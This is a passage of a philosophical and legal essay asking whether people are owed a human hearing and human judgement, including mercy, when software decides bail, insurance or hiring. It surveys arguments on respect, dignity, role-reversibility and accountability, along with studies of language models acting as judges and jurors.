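These findings give reason to doubt that public approval is a good test of whether a procedure is fair. The researchers who ran the 2026 experiments warn of "human-washing", in which token human oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. For example, an insurer could get much of the public credit for human judgement by employing doctors who approve denials without opening the file.

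A machine might produce the same feeling without any human involved. Chen and colleagues describe older research in which people liked computers that flattered them, and gave a computer higher ratings when that same computer collected the ratings. A court could give defendants a patient, polite voice agent whose transcript no judge or algorithm ever used. Many defendants might leave feeling that someone had listened, and would feel cheated if they learned that no one had. Their ratings would measure how convincing the hearing was, but not whether the court owed them a real one.

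Attitudes may also change with experience. None of the people who rated John's case had faced an algorithmic judge, and the 2020 and 2021 participants answered before conversational AI was in common use. Familiarity could increase trust in machines, and Woods notes that people sometimes come to rely too heavily on machines they once distrusted. But someone wrongly refused bail or a job by software could come to trust machines less.

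## Is being heard by a human owed to people whatever the outcome?

Suppose a judge and a program would both jail the man who missed court while in hospital, and both would be right under the law. He might still object to having the program decide. We can't use public opinion to judge whether his objection is justified, because people can be content with a sham hearing or indifferent to losing a real one.

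On one view, a person judged by software instead of a human loses nothing if the software decides as well. In the lecture *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher John Tasioulas (2023) discusses a test that the law professor Eugene Volokh proposed for software judges. If a panel of expert lawyers finds the software's written judgments at least as persuasive as those of human judges, Volokh sees no good reason to keep the human judges, because he thinks we should look at the result and not the method.

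### The argument in steps

The case for the opposite view, that a human hearing has worth even when it changes nothing, runs roughly as follows.

1. Anyone who makes a decision that seriously affects a person owes her respect as a person, and not only a correct result.
2. This respect requires the decision-maker to consider her particular situation, including what she has to say about it, and to take responsibility for what the decision does to her.
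3. Only a moral agent can do these things.
4. Present software is not a moral agent.
5. So an institution that lets software alone make such a decision withholds something it owes her, even if the software decides correctly.

The conclusion allows exceptions. A court might owe a defendant a human hearing and still be right not to hold one if the delay would keep hundreds of others in jail for another month. The argument also doesn't depend on software making mistakes, so more accurate software would not refute it.

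Most of the dispute is about why respect should require that people be heard by a human, and who owes them this. In a lecture announced on OxTalks, Oxford University's events site, the philosopher Linda Eggert considered three possible grounds for a right to a human decision-maker: human dignity, the wish to be judged by an agent who can understand and explain moral reasons, and democratic values.

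### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka starts from duties that judges and doctors already have. A doctor owes care to her patients because she is their doctor, and a judge owes justice and respect to the defendants in his courtroom. A program can predict which treatment will work or propose a sentence, but somebody still has to decide whether to apply the recommendation to this patient or this defendant, knowing what it will mean for that person's life, and an official who only passes on the program's answer has not done so.

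Susienka thinks a judge who rightly sends someone to prison for life should feel how grave this is, and that we would have reason to worry about one who felt nothing. She calls this bearing the moral weight. People are denied recognition respect when nobody bears this weight, or when an institution spreads it across so many people that none of them notices it.

One objection is that AI agents already pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, so perhaps they could bear the responsibility themselves. Susienka answers that they cannot recognise a person or take up a responsibility, because they lack self-consciousness and do not share human vulnerability. Even if a future system could, she would ask whether people should hand their duties to something outside the relationships that created those duties. This second reply is weaker, because duties that come with a role can pass to a newcomer,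 as when a surgeon hands a patient over to a colleague who has never met her.

A bigger difficulty is that moral weight sounds like a state of mind. Two judges may say the same words and make the same decision when only one of them is troubled by it. A defendant couldn't tell which one was, and a court couldn't enforce a requirement to be troubled. The argument works better if it rests mainly on Susienka's other idea, that someone must endorse the decision as her own. Others can at least partly check this by asking the judge why she decided as she did and seeing whether she knows the case.

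The argument also supports a human decision more directly than a human hearing, since a judge could agonise over a file without meeting anyone. To justify a hearing, we must also assume that a judge can't take someone's situation seriously without letting them describe it. That is plausible in bail, where the file may omit a hospital stay, but less so where the file already contains everything the person would say.

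### What the judge loses

Susienka believes that handing over grave decisions also diminishes the people who used to make them. Judges who must apply a law to one person after another repeatedly face the question of whether the law is good. She takes this point from the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. Her examples include juries that acquit a defendant because they think the law is unjust. Even if a program could perfectly predict what judges would decide under the present law, people would have fewer occasions to ask whether a sentence was too harsh, because no judge would have to impose it.

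This is a prediction about how people's abilities and habits will change, and Susienka offers little direct evidence for it. If she is right, society has a good reason to keep its judges in practice. But a defendant can hardly demand a hearing because it would be good for the judge, and judges could presumably stay in practice by hearing only some cases.

### A coin toss and a simulated jury

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) make an argument that depends less on what a judge feels. They imagine a judge who decides on bail by flipping a coin and freely tells the defendant so. Her honesty doesn't help, because she has ignored the rights and interests he has at stake. She has failed to show what they call due consideration, which requires deciding in a way that responds appropriately to a person's moral claims on the process.

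Some of these claims concern evidence. In another of their examples, a program rates a defendant as high risk because of his long criminal record, but his neurologist testifies that a brain tumour, since removed, caused the crimes. A judge who ignored the testimony would treat him unfairly, however accurate the program is on average. Other claims concern what to do once the facts are known. An employer who has promised one of her staff a new post must give that promise some weight when she fills the post.

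Software could in principle respect many such claims, and Grant and colleagues accept that a simple model whose rules people can read will often handle evidence better than a human. Their conclusion that a human must decide therefore has to rest on a further duty. To find it, they imagine that scientists can build a perfect model of any juror. The court selects jurors in the usual way and sends them home, and the models hear the evidence and return the verdict. Each model follows the same rules of reasoning as its juror and always reaches the same answer.

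Grant and colleagues think this would still be wrong. A juror who carefully works out what a defendant is due takes responsibility for the verdict on behalf of the community, and so respects him as a fellow member. Nobody does this when the models decide. They derive a duty they call agential consideration, which requires a moral agent to do the reasoning in good faith. A human who simply defers to a program doesn't satisfy it, but a judge who consults a score and then examines the case carefully can.

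The example is a good test of Volokh's view because it removes every difference in accuracy and reasoning. Someone who cares only about results could answer that replacing the jurors feels wrong because nobody would trust a real model to be perfect. The example may also persuade largely because juries have a special role, speaking for the public when they declare someone a criminal. If an insurer replaced the employee who approves windscreen repairs with a perfect copy, few customers would feel wronged. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of replacing jurors could sometimes outweigh the loss.

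### Is dignity too vague?

An older body of legal thought connects dignity with due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure when the government takes away someone's liberty or property. Huq quotes the administrative law scholar Jerry Mashaw, who wrote that people need to explain and justify their actions, and that "the loss of the opportunity to do so denies our self-worth". Mashaw's argument supports giving people a hearing more directly than Susienka's does. The man who was in hospital may badly want to say he wasn't running from the court, even if the judge will jail him anyway.

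Huq also cites the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who connects dignity with the rejection of certain kinds of social rank. That idea would count against a court that gave human hearings to defendants with private lawyers and used a program to decide everyone else's cases. It much less clearly counts against a court that used the program for everybody, and Huq doubts that the idea has much to do with algorithms.

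So Mashaw's idea and Waldron's can lead to different conclusions about the same court, which gives some support to the objection that dignity is too vague to settle anything. Huq notes that writers have defended participation as an expression of autonomy and also of dignity, and he takes the overlap as a sign that both words are ambiguous.

Tasioulas names specific goods that a human judge can provide. One is an explanation that justifies the decision. He describes a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture, and another, Lex Machina, that predicts the results of patent cases from facts such as the names of the judges and lawyers. Both can give the right answer for reasons that no court could accept. Another good is solidarity, which he says judge and defendant share because they can both reason about the same law and are both bound by it. He also wants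 a judge who can answer for the decision.

These goods are easier to argue about than dignity, but they don't all require a human. A program that applies a short list of published rules can report exactly which rule decided the case. Solidarity does seem to require a human, though Tasioulas accepts that solidarity may be worth little or nothing if the law is grossly unjust.

Huq's sharper objection is that a machine may protect dignity better. A claimant who goes before an official has to let a powerful stranger examine her failings, perhaps in public and in a hurry, and the official may dislike her. She avoids this with an impersonal program. The woman who left work to care for her father might prefer not to discuss his death with a recruiter. When given the choice, most applicants in the Philippine experiment picked the AI interviewer. But this is a better argument for letting people decline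 a human hearing than for denying one to those who want it. Susienka would also let people choose an AI judge, for instance if they have suffered from biased courts.

### What could the person say that would matter?

Huq distinguishes taking part for its own sake from taking part to give reasons, and doubts that either supports a right to a human decision.

Huq looks at the constitutional right to a lawyer to see whether American law values participation for its own sake. Defendants may represent themselves, but most speak through a lawyer. Huq concludes that the law mainly protects their choice of representative, not their personal involvement, though he treats legal practice as only a rough guide to morality. But a lawyer addresses a judge or jury whose job is to listen. The practice therefore suggests that defendants need not speak for themselves, but it doesn't suggest that nobody needs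 to hear their side. Huq also concedes that he may lack a complete answer to the legal scholar T. R. S. Allan, who argues that the law has a moral claim on citizens' allegiance only if it treats them as responsible participants.

Reasons also matter practically, because the person may know something the program doesn't. Huq replies that where the law fixes in advance which facts count, as a speed limit does, new facts can't change the result. If the program leaves out a fact that should count, he would rather correct the program for everyone than correct one complainant's result.

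Huq also points out that people without a good case will appeal. Alongside Catherine Taylor, whom a background check wrongly flagged, he imagines a group of "Elizabeth Taylors" whose claims were rightly refused. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. Of those 50, 30 appeal, and so do 100 of the 950 rightly refused. A reviewer who accepts 80% of the good appeals and 20% of the bad ones corrects 24 mistakes and makes 20 new ones. If she accepts 30% of the bad ones, she makes 30 new mistakes, and the total rises. Huq adds that money and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case.

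How much a human reviewer's errors matter depends on the decision. Paying for an unnecessary scan is usually a smaller mistake than refusing a necessary one, so an insurer's reviewer could increase the number of errors and still do more good than harm. But in bail, releasing the wrong person may lead to a violent crime.

These objections are about whether hearings improve decisions, but the argument from respect says that people are owed a hearing even when it doesn't improve the decision. Huq replies briefly that he suspects the need for a human listener depends on what we are used to, and that our children may find machine decisions ordinary. They may, but people in the past grew used to plenty of treatment that was still disrespectful.

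### Officials who hear nobody

Many people who face a human decision-maker don't get a hearing either. Utah judges make their first decisions about release from a file, and a former Cigna doctor described rejecting claims with a click. Huq adds that the Supreme Court turns away appeals without giving reasons and that trial judges often dismiss objections the same way. He thinks the modern state would stop functioning if it had to justify everything it did. If officials seldom give people a hearing, people may lose very little when software replaces those officials.

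Tasioulas anticipates the objection that he compares real machines with ideal judges. He replies that we can reasonably hope for a human who explains the decision and answers for it, but not for an AI system that does. This hope is little help to a defendant whose current judge won't listen, but it has a practical basis. A state can order judges who never hear anyone to start doing so, and they are able to comply. If software can't be a moral agent, no instruction will enable it to give the kind of hearing the argument demands.

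If respect requires someone to consider the particular person, then a judge who reads only the file, or a doctor who doesn't read it at all, fails to show respect just as a program does. Eggert warns in an abstract on OxTalks that a right to a human decision may give us "considerably more than we bargained for", and a duty to reform many human procedures could be one example.

### Equal treatment by machine

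Some people think using a machine shows respect because it treats everyone alike. Tasioulas repeats figures on American asylum judges that Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein cite in *Noise*. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. The judges may have had somewhat different cases, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap. An applicant may have had a full hearing and still lost because the case went to the harsher judge.

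Susienka replies that treating everyone the same is not enough for recognition, because an institution can do so while recognizing no one. The example of the coin-flipping judge supports her, since such a judge would give every defendant the same chance and respect none of them. But a consistent program, unlike a coin, can base its decisions on the facts it records, and the asylum seeker who drew the harsh judge might well feel that having a program decide his case would have shown more respect for his equality.

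A court could try to combine consistency with a human hearing by using software to flag judges who stray far from their colleagues, while still letting them hear each case. But the tighter the limits on judges' decisions, the less anything said at the hearing can affect the outcome. Some disagreement between judges is also acceptable. Tasioulas thinks that when values conflict, more than one answer may be reasonable, though this would hardly excuse a gap as wide as the one between the asylum judges.

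### Democratic values

Susienka's concern about judges extends to citizens. She follows the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracy needs every adult to help form the values by which people live together, and that it weakens when people feel their contribution doesn't matter. She worries that leaving more of society's serious decisions to AI will make people feel this way. She cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, and suspects that mistrust between people partly explains this support.

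Tasioulas draws the related conclusion that people may have a right to live in a society that reserves enough important decisions for humans, with each society largely free to choose which ones. That right would protect the public from a dehumanised state, but it wouldn't guarantee anything to a particular defendant. A country could keep human juries for murder trials, let a program decide bail, and perhaps still reserve enough decisions for humans. The man who was in hospital would need another argument for a human decision. Eggert likewise suggests, in the paper's abstract, that broader principles of justice, which can't be reduced to individual rights, may often do more good than a right to a human decision.

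### Do insurers and employers owe a hearing?

Judges act for the state and hold power over people who cannot leave. Insurers and employers do neither, so a duty that comes with the judge's role does not automatically apply to them.

Susienka concentrates on judges, doctors and citizens, but she also mentions a patient who is denied cover for a life-saving treatment. This case fits her argument less well than criminal sentencing does, because the insurer's doctor, not the patient's own, reviews the claim. But the insurer has taken the patient's premiums and promised to pay if she falls ill, and once she is ill she may be unable to buy cover elsewhere. That seems like the sort of relationship that can create a duty to consider her case properly. A driver comparing quotes online has no such relationship with the companies she rejects, and can usually try another.

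Grant and colleagues also argue that a financial adviser may owe a client real moral attention when managing his savings, though she holds no public office. They suggest that the right person to give such attention may sometimes be a representative of the company. But they think employers arguably have no moral obligation to tell applicants the reasoning behind a hiring decision, and note that the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues the opposite.

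Tasioulas thinks the right matters more when a decision seriously affects someone and requires balancing values in ways reasonable people disagree about. He offers hiring, firing and university admission as possible cases, but says automated traffic lights may be too trivial. On this approach, the carer could have a claim on an employer she has never met. But high stakes alone can't be enough, because someone who turns down a marriage proposal doesn't owe the other person a hearing first, even though the refusal may change his life.

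Power may explain part of the difference. A rejected applicant can apply elsewhere, unless most employers in her field use the same screening program and it keeps rejecting her. An insurer has more power over a sick customer than over a healthy one who can switch. If power creates the duty, a large private firm could owe more than a small public office, whatever their official roles.

The time required matters too. If 1,000 people apply for one job, a 15-minute conversation with each would take 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. It is hard to believe that a small employer owes every applicant that. It may still owe them a less demanding form of due consideration, such as a process that doesn't use their race against them or ignore relevant facts they have supplied. Carefully designed software might provide this.

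People seem to have a stronger claim to be heard by a human once an employer has hired them. Dismissing a worker of ten years by automated message seems worse than rejecting a stranger's CV that way, even if both people need the wages equally, because the worker has spent those years doing what the employer asked.

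## Can software weigh circumstances and show mercy?

People who lose out because of a risk score may complain that they were judged as members of a group rather than as individuals. This describes the score accurately, because a score is the frequency of an outcome in a group, but it is less clear that a human judge does anything different.

### People like her

Suppose a defendant once missed a hearing because the court sent the notice to her old address. Police have now arrested her again, and she has the same risk score as 100 past defendants, 27 of whom missed court after their release. Twenty of the 100 had missed their earlier hearing because of a wrong address, and only 2 of these 20 missed court again, compared with 25 of the other 80. A judge who learns about the address can therefore lower the estimate of her risk from 27% to 10%.

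The 10% is also the frequency in a group, only a smaller one, though the defendant might feel that the judge has finally looked at her. Neither the judge nor the program can observe her future. The judge relies on the belief that people who miss court because of a lost letter usually come when they know the date.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that judgements about particular people usually rest on generalisations. We believe even an eyewitness only because we think people who see something clearly and have no reason to lie are usually right. If he is right, nobody can reasonably demand that a human or a program judge without generalising. The defendant can still object that her score left out the most important fact about her absence, so she needs a decision-maker who will consider it.

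Philosophers disagree about which facts a decision-maker must consider to treat someone as an individual. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *"We Are All Different"* (2011), suggests that this means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. By that standard, a program that uses a thousand facts about a job applicant could treat her more as an individual than a recruiter who glances at her CV, though it might also use facts she would rather keep private. Institutions also partly decide what is reasonably available, since a court will not collect reasons if its form has no space for them.

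Benjamin Eidelson connects the idea to autonomy in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013). He asks decision-makers to give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has shaped her own life, and not to belittle her capacity to choose for herself. This helps explain why it seems worse to hold a parent's criminal record against a defendant than her own, even if both predict equally well. Most factors in the PSA concern the defendant's own record, so the tool does fairly well on this test. But if she misses a hearing because the letter about it was lost, the tool counts the absence as though she had decided to stay away. An insurer makes a similar mistake if it treats late payments after a redundancy as carelessness.

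Both accounts require some way for the decision-maker to learn the fact about the address, but neither says that the decision-maker must be human.

### When a general rule fits badly

Aristotle explained in the *Nicomachean Ethics* why no list of relevant facts will ever be complete. Laws have to be general, and human affairs vary too much for a general statement to be right every time. When the lawmaker did not foresee a case, the judge should decide it as the lawmaker would have if present. Aristotle calls this correction equity and compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone.

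Legislators can write some exceptions in advance, as they did with the life events that excuse a damaged credit record. Equity covers whatever they left out. A court that discovers the problem of lost letters could also add a box to its form, as Huq would prefer. That would help everyone who had the same problem later, but it would come too late for the woman whose case revealed it. The next unforeseen fact will also need another box.

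Schauer's more general worry about equity is that an official with the power to correct a rule can also correct it wrongly. Societies adopt rules partly because they do not trust every official to recognise a real exception. Equity therefore needs a decision-maker with good judgement as well as the freedom to depart from the rule.

Mercy differs from equity, though the two are easily confused. A judge who does not hold the lost letter against the woman gives her only what she is due, because she never chose to stay away. Justice concerns what people deserve, whereas mercy is by definition undeserved, according to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice of a lecture by the legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez. A man who skips his trial only because he fears prison has no excuse, so a judge who gives him a lighter sentence than he deserves because his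 wife is dying shows him mercy.

Mercy fits most naturally in sentencing. A bail judge is not supposed to punish anyone, so mercy at a bail hearing can mean little more than accepting some extra risk. An insurer might show mercy by paying a claim on a policy that lapsed the day before, and an employer might do so by hiring someone who narrowly failed a test. But other customers may then bear the cost of the claim, and a better-qualified applicant may miss out on the job.

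### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, give a reason to keep human judges even if they are no more accurate than software. They call it role-reversibility, the condition that those who judge could themselves be judged in the same way. Their main example is the criminal jury, where a juror who convicts someone of theft could later face a jury on a similar charge. They think this gives judgement a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes it a form of self-rule, since the people who impose the law also live under it. A program cannot go to prison or lose its livelihood, so they write that the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until it has robot defendants.

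A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, links the idea to the rule of law. It contrasts democracies, where anyone who dispenses justice must also be subject to it, with authoritarian systems that place officials above the people they judge.

The strength of the reversibility requirement depends on whether decision-makers must have a realistic chance of trading places with the people they judge, or only a possible one. A bail judge is subject to the same law as everyone else, but a judge with a salary and a house will probably never sit in jail because they can't pay $7,500. Insurance staff and recruiters are often more likely to trade places, because most of them have bought insurance and applied for jobs themselves. If the chance must be realistic, the argument may fit some private firms better than some courts, although the point about self-rule mainly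 concerns the state.

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends. It may be necessary while judges are human, but software judges might achieve the same ends without it. One such end might be to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never have to bear. Subjecting judges to the same law is a sensible safeguard when they are people, because people tend to protect themselves. A program has no money or liberty to protect, and the legislators who approve its rules would still have to live under them.

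The reply is convincing if role-reversibility is only meant to guard against selfish judges, but weaker if it is also meant to let citizens govern one another. An impartial program would not achieve that, however good its decisions, because no citizen would be doing the judging. To defeat the argument entirely, Ebrahimi Afrouzi would have to show that citizens can still govern one another when software does the judging, or that this kind of self-government is less valuable than it seems.

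### Could mercy follow a rule?

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that role-reversibility makes mercy possible. They trace the idea through Anaximander, Aristotle and Seneca. They also claim that a humane legal system can't do without mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

The second claim is much stronger than saying that today's programs are unmerciful. One argument for it starts from the definition of mercy as undeserved. If a statute halved the usual sentence for every thief with a dying wife, such a thief would be entitled to the reduction, and a judge who granted it would only be applying the law. So any rule precise enough to program seems to turn mercy into an entitlement.

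Following rules and being predictable do not by themselves rule out mercy. A legislature can pass a general amnesty for people who deserved their sentences, and we may reasonably call that merciful even though clerks or software carry it out by checking a list. Modern language models don't work through a list of conditions anyway, so the lack of a rule for mercy doesn't by itself stop them from recommending it. A judge who always takes pity on the recently bereaved is still showing mercy, even if her colleagues could predict her decisions.

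The claim that software cannot show mercy is stronger if it rests on the judge's state of mind. On this view, a merciful judge has the power to impose a deserved penalty but holds back because she recognises something of herself in the offender. A program could recommend the same sentence without being merciful. But the claim then depends on which mental capacities software lacks, and on whether a lenient sentence is worth less to the offender when nobody felt anything in choosing it.

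### What a machine might lack

In a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that no list of rules can capture moral judgement. It takes abilities they think robots cannot have, such as moral imagination or perceiving that a fact matters morally. They also argue that even a robot that always made the right decision would not make it for the right reasons. They compare it to a racist soldier who kills only legitimate targets but does so out of hatred. Most of us would object to sending him to war, even though he breaks none of its rules.

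The first argument fits programs whose engineers write down rules, but language models learn from enormous numbers of examples, including people's discussions of hard moral cases. Whether such a model has moral imagination is open to dispute, but our inability to write down the rules no longer settles the question. The second argument holds up better because it doesn't depend on the machine making mistakes. A program isn't full of hatred, though, so a soldier who felt nothing would be a closer comparison, and many defendants would rather face an indifferent judge than a hostile one.

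In *Artificial Wisdom?*, Davis (2019) raises a similar doubt about law. He suggests that judges need moral judgement, that moral judgement needs a first-person perspective, and that computers may be unable to have one. He illustrates this with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory, in which a judge asks how well an interpretation fits existing law and how well it can be morally justified. Software might become better than people at judging fit. But in the case of the insurance customer who fell behind while supporting a friend with cancer, past decisions may fit either answer, and choosing between the answers then requires moral judgement. Davis offers his essay as the beginnings of an argument, and its third step, that computers cannot have a point of view, is the hardest to establish.

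Ebrahimi Afrouzi rejects the argument from role-reversibility, but he still thinks it would not be enough for software to predict what a wise judge would say and repeat it. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), he imagines a monster that predicts every human judgment word for word from patterns in earlier texts. The monster rules that Tom should pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the monster can answer only that certain strings of letters tend to follow certain others. That explains how it arrived at the ruling but gives Tom no reason to pay. A human judge would also fail to give him a reason if her only explanation was that she had missed lunch.

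Grant and colleagues' simulated jurors followed the same rules of reasoning as the people they replaced. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's monster is a clearer example of a right answer reached without reasons, because he stipulates that it can only match patterns. He holds that AI judges would likewise rest on correlations, but this step from the monster to real software is disputed. Describing a human judge's brain as nothing but cells firing would also leave out the judge's reasons. To show that software differs from the brain in this respect, he needs to explain why the reasons are real in the brain and absent from the program.

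A language model will generate reasons for its decision if Tom asks. The law professor Eric Posner doubts that those reasons produced the decision, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of his April 2026 lecture. He has a similar doubt about human judges, whose published opinions may not give their real reasons. In either case, Tom could still examine the stated reasons and appeal if they were bad.

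In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), Robert Sparrow argues that a moral dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it, and that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of whoever makes it. If a magistrate whose own husband has died tells the man with the dying wife that she understands, her words mean something that the same words on a screen do not. The argument fits mercy better than it fits most legal decisions, because we usually want a ruling to be one that another judge would also have made.

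### From fixed scores to free accounts

Programs differ widely in the facts they can take in. A fixed score like the PSA has a set number of inputs, so the woman with the lost letter and the man who was in hospital can't change their scores by explaining what happened. The only remedy is for a human to override the score or redesign it.

A language model can read whatever a person writes. Someone could explain that a letter went to her old address, attach proof of when she moved, and mention something nobody thought to ask about. This removes the oldest practical objection to automated judgement, that the program has no place for an unforeseen fact. But the model may still ignore that fact or give it far too much weight.

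### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested how the model GPT-4o handles this kind of information. They repeated an earlier experiment in which 31 American federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The case had four versions, which varied in whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

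Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to act more like a human judge, without success. They call it a formalist, meaning a judge who applies legal rules strictly.

In his lecture, Posner described another experiment, on the rules that determine which state's or country's law applies to a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the law or the facts wrong, while the models were completely consistent and made no mistakes. He suggested that this might be a weakness as well as a strength, asking, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Models learn from published opinions, which give the official version of how judges decide and leave out much of what influences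 them.

The comparison with students does not show which of them decided better. Students might be rigid because they lack the experience to know when a rule produces a bad result, or the judges might have grown used to trusting their feelings. The experiment also used a form of sympathy that the law treats as irrelevant. A judge moved by it might be showing mercy, or might be biased towards likeable people. The experiment does not show how GPT-4o would treat a fact that ought to matter, such as the wrong address. Each of the four versions also had only about eight of the 31 judges, enough to detect a large effect but not to measure it precisely.

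### Simulated jurors and a defendant's statement

Newer models sometimes change their verdict when a defendant makes a statement. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 language models play American jurors in 500 invented criminal cases. Each model played 12 jurors with different political views and decided each case with and without a statement of about 15 sentences from the defendant. GPT-5.4, one of the 20 models, wrote the statements, and a practising lawyer reviewed them.

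The statement made no difference in 68% to 86% of decisions, depending on the model. When it did matter, it often led to a harsher verdict. Verdicts became harsher on average in 15 of the 20 models, though no average change exceeded 0.6 points on a 15-point severity scale. Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt, and others found strong emotion suspicious. Wu cites research in which human jurors react similarly.

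In one case, a woman who had concealed a murder weapon explained in a statement that she was protecting her family from retaliation. Gemini 3 Flash, playing a particular juror, convicted her without the statement and acquitted her with it. This looks like what equity requires, since her explanation bears on how much she is to blame. But the defendant's background had a more consistent influence than emotion or remorse. With most models, a statement helped more when the defendant's background was likely to appeal to someone with the juror's politics.

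Wu had the models play characters with specified politics, so the results don't show how they would decide if a court asked them to be impartial. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question. Still, the study makes it harder to generalise from GPT-4o's indifference to sympathy, because a model's response to a personal appeal evidently depends on the model and the role it has been given.

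### Open to persuasion, but not too open

Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that a decision-maker who can't be persuaded gives nobody a fair hearing. A judge who always agrees with the better speaker is no use either. Suttle and Lillis tested language models on 15 difficult appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales that had each divided the real judges. Four models of differing ability wrote arguments for each side, and 20 models or versions of models acted as judge.

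Every judge model was persuadable. When the most and least convincing advocates argued against each other, the more convincing one won between 63% and more than 90% of the time, depending on the judge. These were hard cases in which either answer was defensible, so some influence is desirable. But a defendant who explains himself badly could lose to a prosecutor who writes well, even if the defendant has better reasons.

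Suttle and Lillis then took the trials with the most unequal advocates and swapped the order of the two sides. The winner changed in 11% of trials for the steadiest model and 58% for the least steady. Randomness alone does not explain this, because nearly all the models were much more consistent when they decided the same cases without arguments. The judges in these trials were all models, so the figures don't show whether humans would do better. They show that some models can read a full account from each side and still decide partly based on which side came first. A court that used such a model could present each case in both orders and send it to a human if the answers differed.

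### Mercy that depends on the judge

Human judges also vary, so a defendant's chance of mercy may depend on which judge he gets. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal article, reports that people disagree with one another on legal tasks much more than models do, even when the models come from different families and receive different prompts. If courts replaced judges with models, defendants would probably be treated more equally, but perhaps none of them would receive mercy.

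Some philosophers would not regret the loss of mercy. *Mercy in Context*, an article in the Texas Law Review, quotes Jeffrie Murphy's description of mercy as "a vice—a product of morally dangerous sentimentality". It also cites Dan Markel, who thinks that mercy to an offender undermines fair dealing with both the offender and the victim. Others hold that criminal courts contradict their own purpose if they show mercy. Its defenders include Martha Nussbaum, Antony Duff and Carol Steiker.

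If two men deserve five years for the same crime and a judge gives one of them three, the other can fairly ask why the state was kinder to someone who had done the same thing. A defender of unequal mercy might answer that he isn't wronged, because he still receives only what he deserves. This is a good answer when a private person forgives a debt, because the money is hers to give up, but a judge uses public power.

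People find it easier to think "that could have been me" about someone who resembles them. Wu cites studies in which human jurors were more lenient towards defendants similar to themselves, although they were sometimes harsher on members of their own group who had betrayed its values. The feeling that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson value in role-reversibility may therefore favour defendants who look and sound like the judge. In Virginia, departures from risk scores went with longer sentences for black offenders, which is a reason to take this worry seriously.

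Sparks and Jayaram (2022) go further in *Rule by Automation*, arguing that removing officials' discretion can make citizens freer and more equal. A person who depends on an official's goodwill is subordinate to that official, even a kind one, and has reason to flatter them. Automation can end that dependence. But someone must still choose the rules and decide when to change them, and people could be just as dependent on whoever does so.

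These objections apply much less to equity. If one judge excuses the woman with the lost letter and another doesn't, the second has made a mistake, and courts should try to make such decisions more consistent. Software might help by showing judges how their colleagues treated similar explanations. With mercy, there may be no single right answer. Posner said in his lecture that even if a case is so close that the judge might as well toss a coin, he would want a person to toss it, because others could then dispute the result. If judges gave public reasons, that would not make mercy equal, but others could see who tends to receive it.

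Nobody is entitled to mercy, so a defendant can't claim a right to a human judge on the ground that a human would be merciful. He can more plausibly claim a right to ask for mercy from someone who has the power to grant it.

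## Who answers for an automated decision, and does a human reviewer help?

If a judge refuses to show mercy, the defendant knows who refused and can usually appeal. A customer whose insurer's software rejects her claim may not know whom to turn to. The call centre can blame the program, the company that wrote the program can blame the insurer's settings, and the insurer can point to the doctor who signed the letter. People expect a human decision-maker to provide accountability, but they use that word to mean giving reasons, taking blame or paying for harm.

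### Reasons, blame and payment

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, take an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which a captain gets drunk and wrecks his ship. A court convicts the captain of criminal negligence, but his employer has to pay for the lost lives and property. The survivors would presumably also want to know why he was drunk on duty, and the captain is the one who owes them that explanation.

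An automated decision can also involve one of these without the others. An insurer might settle a disputed claim without explaining the refusal or admitting fault, and a court could publish exactly how its risk score works even if nobody is to blame for a particular mistake. People also want different things. A patient with a large hospital bill may care most about the money, while the woman who left work to care for her father might accept an explanation of why the employer turned her down.

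Blame has the strictest conditions. In Rubel and colleagues' account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had a duty to prevent it, her conduct is a key part of why it happened, and she had the necessary capacities, including access to the relevant information. Others can then fairly ask her to explain her intentions and reasons. This account doesn't apply to software. We may be glad that an autopilot steered a ship through a storm, but it would be odd to admire the autopilot, or to resent it if the ship sank.

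Courts give special weight to reasons. *The Problem of Opacity* (2020) explains that in common law systems only the legal basis for a ruling binds lower courts, that appeal courts check the stated reasons for errors, and that a judge's failure to give reasons can be a ground of appeal. A rejected job applicant usually has no similar way to challenge an unexplained decision.

### The responsibility gap

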